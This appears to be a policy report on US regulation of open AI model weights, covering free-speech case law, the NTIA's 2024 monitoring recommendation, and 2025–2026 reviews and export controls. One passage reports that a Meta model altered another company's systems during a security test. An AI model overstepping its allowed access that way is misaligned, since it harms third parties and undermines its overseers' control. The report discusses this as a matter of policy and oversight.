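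The signatories' only source for the claim that controls might be impractical was a 2020 paper by Carrick Flynn, who thought new controls on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to succeed. He was writing four years before them, about much weaker systems. A later article in Just Security gives more specific reasons: developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

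### Whether weights are speech

The signatories wrote that courts "may find" that export controls on weights raise issues under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They cited two cases from the 1990s disputes over encryption software.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The export rules treated posting them online as an export. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but told him he might need a licence for an electronic copy of the same book.

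In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The Commerce Department had recently changed the export rules at issue, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking them down.

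Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics, brought the second case. A panel of another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in his favour by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The signatories disclosed the withdrawal in their footnote. The full court never ruled, so the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

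Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied directly to the letter. He argued that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. The Ninth Circuit judges had expressly declined to rule on machine-readable object code, and *Junger* was about source code. The Abundance Institute told the NTIA that people have a free-speech interest in publishing weights, which it had compared to object code. If that comparison is right, neither case settles the matter in the institute's favour.

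Rozenshtein also repeated the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that a padlock isn't speech, even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

Weights might still have some protection. Rozenshtein considered comparing them to scientific data, which may be protected even when nobody can read it in raw form, but answered that people mainly use weights to run a model. His answer is less convincing when applied to researchers who download weights to study them. The signatories had this work in mind when they warned about hindering "scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein also accepted that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, but pointed out that most people use models without having the weights.

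Other lawyers disagree about how far the First Amendment reaches. Paradis (2024) thought that laws aimed at language models raised urgent free-speech questions. He discussed a Supreme Court ruling that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose what to show users. A developer might similarly argue that it exercises judgment when it trains a model to answer in a particular way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that weights will almost never be human expression, because no human writes them or can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considered the question open and recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

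The signatories were therefore right to say "may", but the two cases give them only modest support. Even if courts decided that weights were speech, the government could restrict them with a good enough reason. In 2001 another appeals court held that the First Amendment covered the source code of a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it.

### The NTIA's choice

The NTIA considered three options in its July 2024 report: restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness.

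Restrictions might make it harder for people to develop biological weapons, or for rival countries to build on American models. But they could also slow safety research and push investment and talent abroad, and they would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. The government could instead promote openness through subsidies or its own purchasing. The agency thought a hands-off approach would burden developers least but leave officials less able to understand and respond to new risks.

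Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it respond to particular risks. It would also be expensive, and companies might have to disclose sensitive information.

The NTIA advised against restricting model weights "at this time" and chose to monitor risks instead. It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restricting weights immediately would also have made it harder to gather better evidence. The NTIA proposed that officials collect evidence about each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks.

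A sample table in the report shows how this might work for the risk that AI will enable more people to make a weapon. Officials would track how much education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get.

Suppose tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree could now do the task, and that specialist suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions. The table would then give officials the option of restricting either certain classes of models, both open and closed, or the materials. If the task still required a doctorate, the table would list only restrictions on the materials.

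The table also shows when downstream action might be enough. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the entry for someone with a master's degree would be "do nothing". But if a hobbyist could make the weapon despite those regulations, the only option listed is to restrict models. The agency meant the table as an illustration and did not suggest actual thresholds. It also did not say how certain the testers would have to be before officials moved from one column to the next, which could be the hardest decision in practice.

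### Where the NTIA and the signatories differed

The NTIA agreed with the signatories that the most effective response will often be downstream of the model. It suggested better filters for phishing emails, stronger moderation on online platforms and limits on dangerous materials. It also noted that several agencies had already said their powers covered AI, including in cases of discrimination. It wanted the government to support open research, including through subsidies.

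The agency took no side on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. It cited CDT's argument that the amendment might protect them and Rozenshtein's reply, and wrote that courts would have to decide. But it thought a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

The agency went further than the signatories, who had asked for better testing standards. It wanted the government, where it had legal authority, to require audits of some closed models as an early warning about open ones. The agency also wanted officials to decide which open models needed testing before release and to publish the results where possible.

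The NTIA differed most from the signatories in keeping restrictions as an option. If the evidence became strong enough, the government could require licences before release or order hosting sites to remove weights. The agency named export control law as one possible source of authority, although the signatories had warned against broad export controls. The signatories had not ruled out every restriction, so the two positions are compatible if any future controls are narrow and based on good evidence.

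### US policy since the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The NTIA had only given advice, so the revocation lifted no restrictions on open weights. But the order had also provided for the government to collect safety-test results from some developers, which the NTIA considered a step towards better evidence.

Days earlier, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that covered the weights of some advanced models but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox* compares this approach to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged the development of open-weight models.

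Some federal testing continued after the AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025, the center published an evaluation comparing open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models.

The government intervened more in 2026, mainly with closed models. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the review focuses on hacking abilities and other security risks, and the order creates no compulsory licensing.

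Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

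The episode supports the signatories' warning about the harm export controls can do. One legal technology company sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access. EFF, the digital-rights group that signed the 2024 letter and had represented Bernstein, argued that code was still speech and that the government had not restricted other models with similar hacking abilities. But the dispute was about access to an online service, not publishing weights, so it does not directly test the letter's constitutional argument. The episode also shows why controls are easier to enforce on closed models, which the developer can switch off.

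*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models. They alleged that Chinese developers had trained models on the outputs of closed American ones, a technique called distillation. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They argued that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems.

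On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews, which left out American open-weight models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, cited people familiar with the plan in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) as saying that it covered only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities. They also said officials might review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply.

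MacCarthy opposed a general ban on open models but thought the exemption made no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. He asked why publishing the weights should spare a model the same scrutiny. He also thought a ban on models that failed their tests would be easier to enforce than critics claimed, because most people get weights from a hosting site or run them on a large company's servers, and US law can reach both. Such a ban would deter ordinary users and businesses, but it would do less to stop someone who already has a copy of a model small enough to run at home, or who uses servers abroad.

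By October the US still had no general ban on Chinese open models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), which described narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying Congress to keep open models available.

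### Whether the government built the monitoring

The United States has put in place parts of what the NTIA recommended. Reviewing closed models before release fits the agency's plan for early warning. But the reviews are voluntary, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not published the framework for them by September. The following month, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. So outsiders can't tell whether officials have set thresholds like those in the NTIA's table, or what they would do if an open model crossed one.

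The NTIA had also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If a review of a closed model takes the full 30 days, officials would have roughly three to six months left to prepare before open models caught up.
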